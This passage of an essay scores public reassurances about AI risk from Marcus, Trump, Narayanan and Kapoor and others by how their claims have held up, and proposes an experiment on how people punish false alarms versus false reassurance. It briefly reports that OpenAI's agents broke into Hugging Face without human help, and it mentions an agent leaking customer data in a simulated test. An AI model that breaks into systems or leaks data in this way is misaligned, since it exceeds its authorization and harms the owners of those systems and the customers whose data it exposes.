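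Gary Marcus is harder to score. His essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in Nautilus in March 2022. If it was a forecast that progress would stall, it failed badly. But Marcus was arguing that neural networks needed help from older, rule-based methods, and he has since cited models that run computer code as support. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone's help. Like his remark about AI and human scientists, his statement described 2025 and soon went out of date.

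Marcus (2026) gave his newest reassurance in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He accepted that AI was already doing harm and that machines would presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he argued that nobody had explained well how a superintelligent AI with bad motives would kill every human.

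This is probably right, but Marcus will gain almost no credibility for it. Evan Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade, spread evenly, implies about 4 percent by the end of 2030. If people are still here then, a listener who had trusted the two equally should shift only from 50 to 51 percent in Marcus's favor. Marcus also says that society should work much harder on AI safety and that even 10 or 20 years would not be long, so citing him as proof that there is nothing to worry about misrepresents him.

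*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay Archer and Suhendra published after the summer's incidents (2026), is a narrower reassurance. They concede in the subtitle that the systems "still pose risks". A coder should enter it as a claim that AI systems are not rebelling, which further break-ins could not refute unless investigators also found out why the agents broke in.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

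The most prominent reassurance came from President Trump. On September 14, 2026, he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that he mocked the idea of robots "marching into our Cities" in another post.

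"All other things bad" is so broad that, read literally, it was false when he wrote it, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. A coder who refuses to read "could" as "will" in a warning should be equally generous to this reassurance and record only the claim about takeover and extinction. That claim is open, has no deadline and implies a probability close to zero.

Two weeks later Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In November Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

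Trump's words implied a higher probability of danger in November than in September, but his policy did not reverse. The day before the "hoax" posts, he had already said that guardrails could be added, even as he rejected a slowdown, according to *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026). He also continued to oppose anything that might help China. Someone who thinks a danger is a hoax has only political reasons to accept even a small precaution against it, and AI had become a political problem for Trump by September. By November he was calling the risks manageable, which at least implies that they exist. The coder should keep the September entry and add a second one for November.

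### A revision that deserves fair scoring

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI's effects on society, are often cited against forecasts of superintelligence. They compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and wrote that calling it normal "is not to understate its impact". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called AI transformative, expected it to keep improving quickly and took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research.

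The sceptics' central forecast is the same in both years, though a hostile reader could say they had given in. They still expect slow adaptation by people and organizations to limit how fast society changes, however capable the models become. In one of their examples, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years, so they next ask whether trials can be made faster. Fast progress in mathematics and coding therefore doesn't refute their forecast, but they shouldn't get credit for predicting that progress either.

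Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They have started testing this by asking expert reviewers to judge research papers written by AI agents. The reviewers firmly rejected the first round, and the team plans to repeat the exercise with better models. Most reassuring sources have done far less to risk being proved wrong. If reviewers began accepting such papers, the three would have to give up part of their case. Their forecast about slow adaptation still has no date or measure, but they could add both by naming an industry and saying how much they expect AI to have changed it by 2029.

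### Who has paid for being wrong

| Reassurance | State | Penalty so far |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: text alone can't teach basic physics | Failed | Critics still quote it |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Failed as a forecast of a stall; disputed as an argument about methods | No lost role |
| Trump, September 2026: takeover is a hoax | Open, no deadline | No correction |
| Huang, 2026: the risks are overblown | Open, no deadline | None found |
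| Marcus, September 2026: no extinction by 2030 | Open | None due |
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2026: institutions set the pace | Open, no deadline | None due |

Nobody in the table seems to have lost a job over a reassurance. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, apparently because of a disagreement about research. When Reuters covered Trump's November remark, it noted that he used to favor letting companies police themselves but did not mention his use of the word "hoax" eight weeks earlier. By contrast, critics were still quoting Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists ten years after he made it. This comparison is weak, though, because it relies on one news story and because Hinton's forecast had a deadline that had passed, while Trump's claim has none.

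People who warn about AI can also be punished before the outcome is known. Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon, describes people spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. People who dismiss AI face some early criticism too. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) accuses the American left of mocking and ignoring the technology. It also quotes an OpenAI employee's forecast of a later penalty, that in about ten years the left will see this as "a generational mistake".

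Companies have received the most explicit correction. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but concluded that the company's August 2026 risk report had understated how much AI research was speeding up. A coder should therefore lower Anthropic's score for its claims about the pace of progress, but not for its reassurance about catastrophe. METR could make this correction only because Anthropic had let outsiders see internal data, so a company that discloses less can more easily avoid being corrected.

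### The law punishes sellers

Legal penalties fall mostly on assurances of safety. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that its protections for young users lead the industry. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. California's suit of November 16 differs slightly in alleging that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, whatever the company said about them.

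No comparable case seems to exist against anyone for exaggerating the risks of AI. A company that calls its own product dangerous gives customers little to sue over, and an exaggerated warning usually damages only the reputation of whoever issued it.

But this asymmetry depends on who is speaking as much as on what they say. Consumer law applies to businesses that mislead their customers. LeCun's podcast interview and Trump's posts are opinions about the future, and neither man would owe damages if they proved wrong. The cases are also unproven, and they concern harms such as bad medical advice and encouragement of suicide, which have little to do with forecasts of extinction. They may still push companies towards more warnings and fewer promises, much as drug makers list even unlikely side effects. If so, an audience should treat a company's warning as slightly weaker evidence of danger,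 because its lawyers would want one anyway.

### An experiment that would settle more

No reassurance about an AI catastrophe has failed outright, so nobody can yet measure how the public would punish such a failure. The gremlin experiment suggests that people may treat false alarms and false reassurance alike when they should not, and the L'Aquila trial suggests that they punish false reassurance severely once people have died. Neither case involved AI, and one trial is not enough to distinguish anger about a forecast from grief about its consequences.

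Researchers could test whether people punish the two errors equally by using messages about smaller AI failures, such as whether an agent will leak a customer's data in a simulated office. One adviser would put the chance of a leak at 80 percent and another at 20 percent. Whether or not the agent leaked the data, the mistaken adviser would have given the actual outcome a quarter of the probability that the other adviser gave it. A listener who trusted both equally at first and updated by Bayes' rule would therefore lower their trust in the mistaken adviser from 50 to 20 percent in either case. If real listeners' trust fell further after one error than after the other, that would show that they punish that error more.

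The researchers should also measure how much participants pay to follow the adviser next time, since what people say about trust can differ from what they do. They could vary the size of the loss, and describe the adviser to some participants as a company employee and to others as an independent scientist. If ratings of trust on a 100-point scale typically vary by 25 points between people, about 400 participants in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference. A second version with advisers who say 10 percent and 1 percent would be closer to the real argument about AI, but it would need many more rounds because nothing would happen in most of them.
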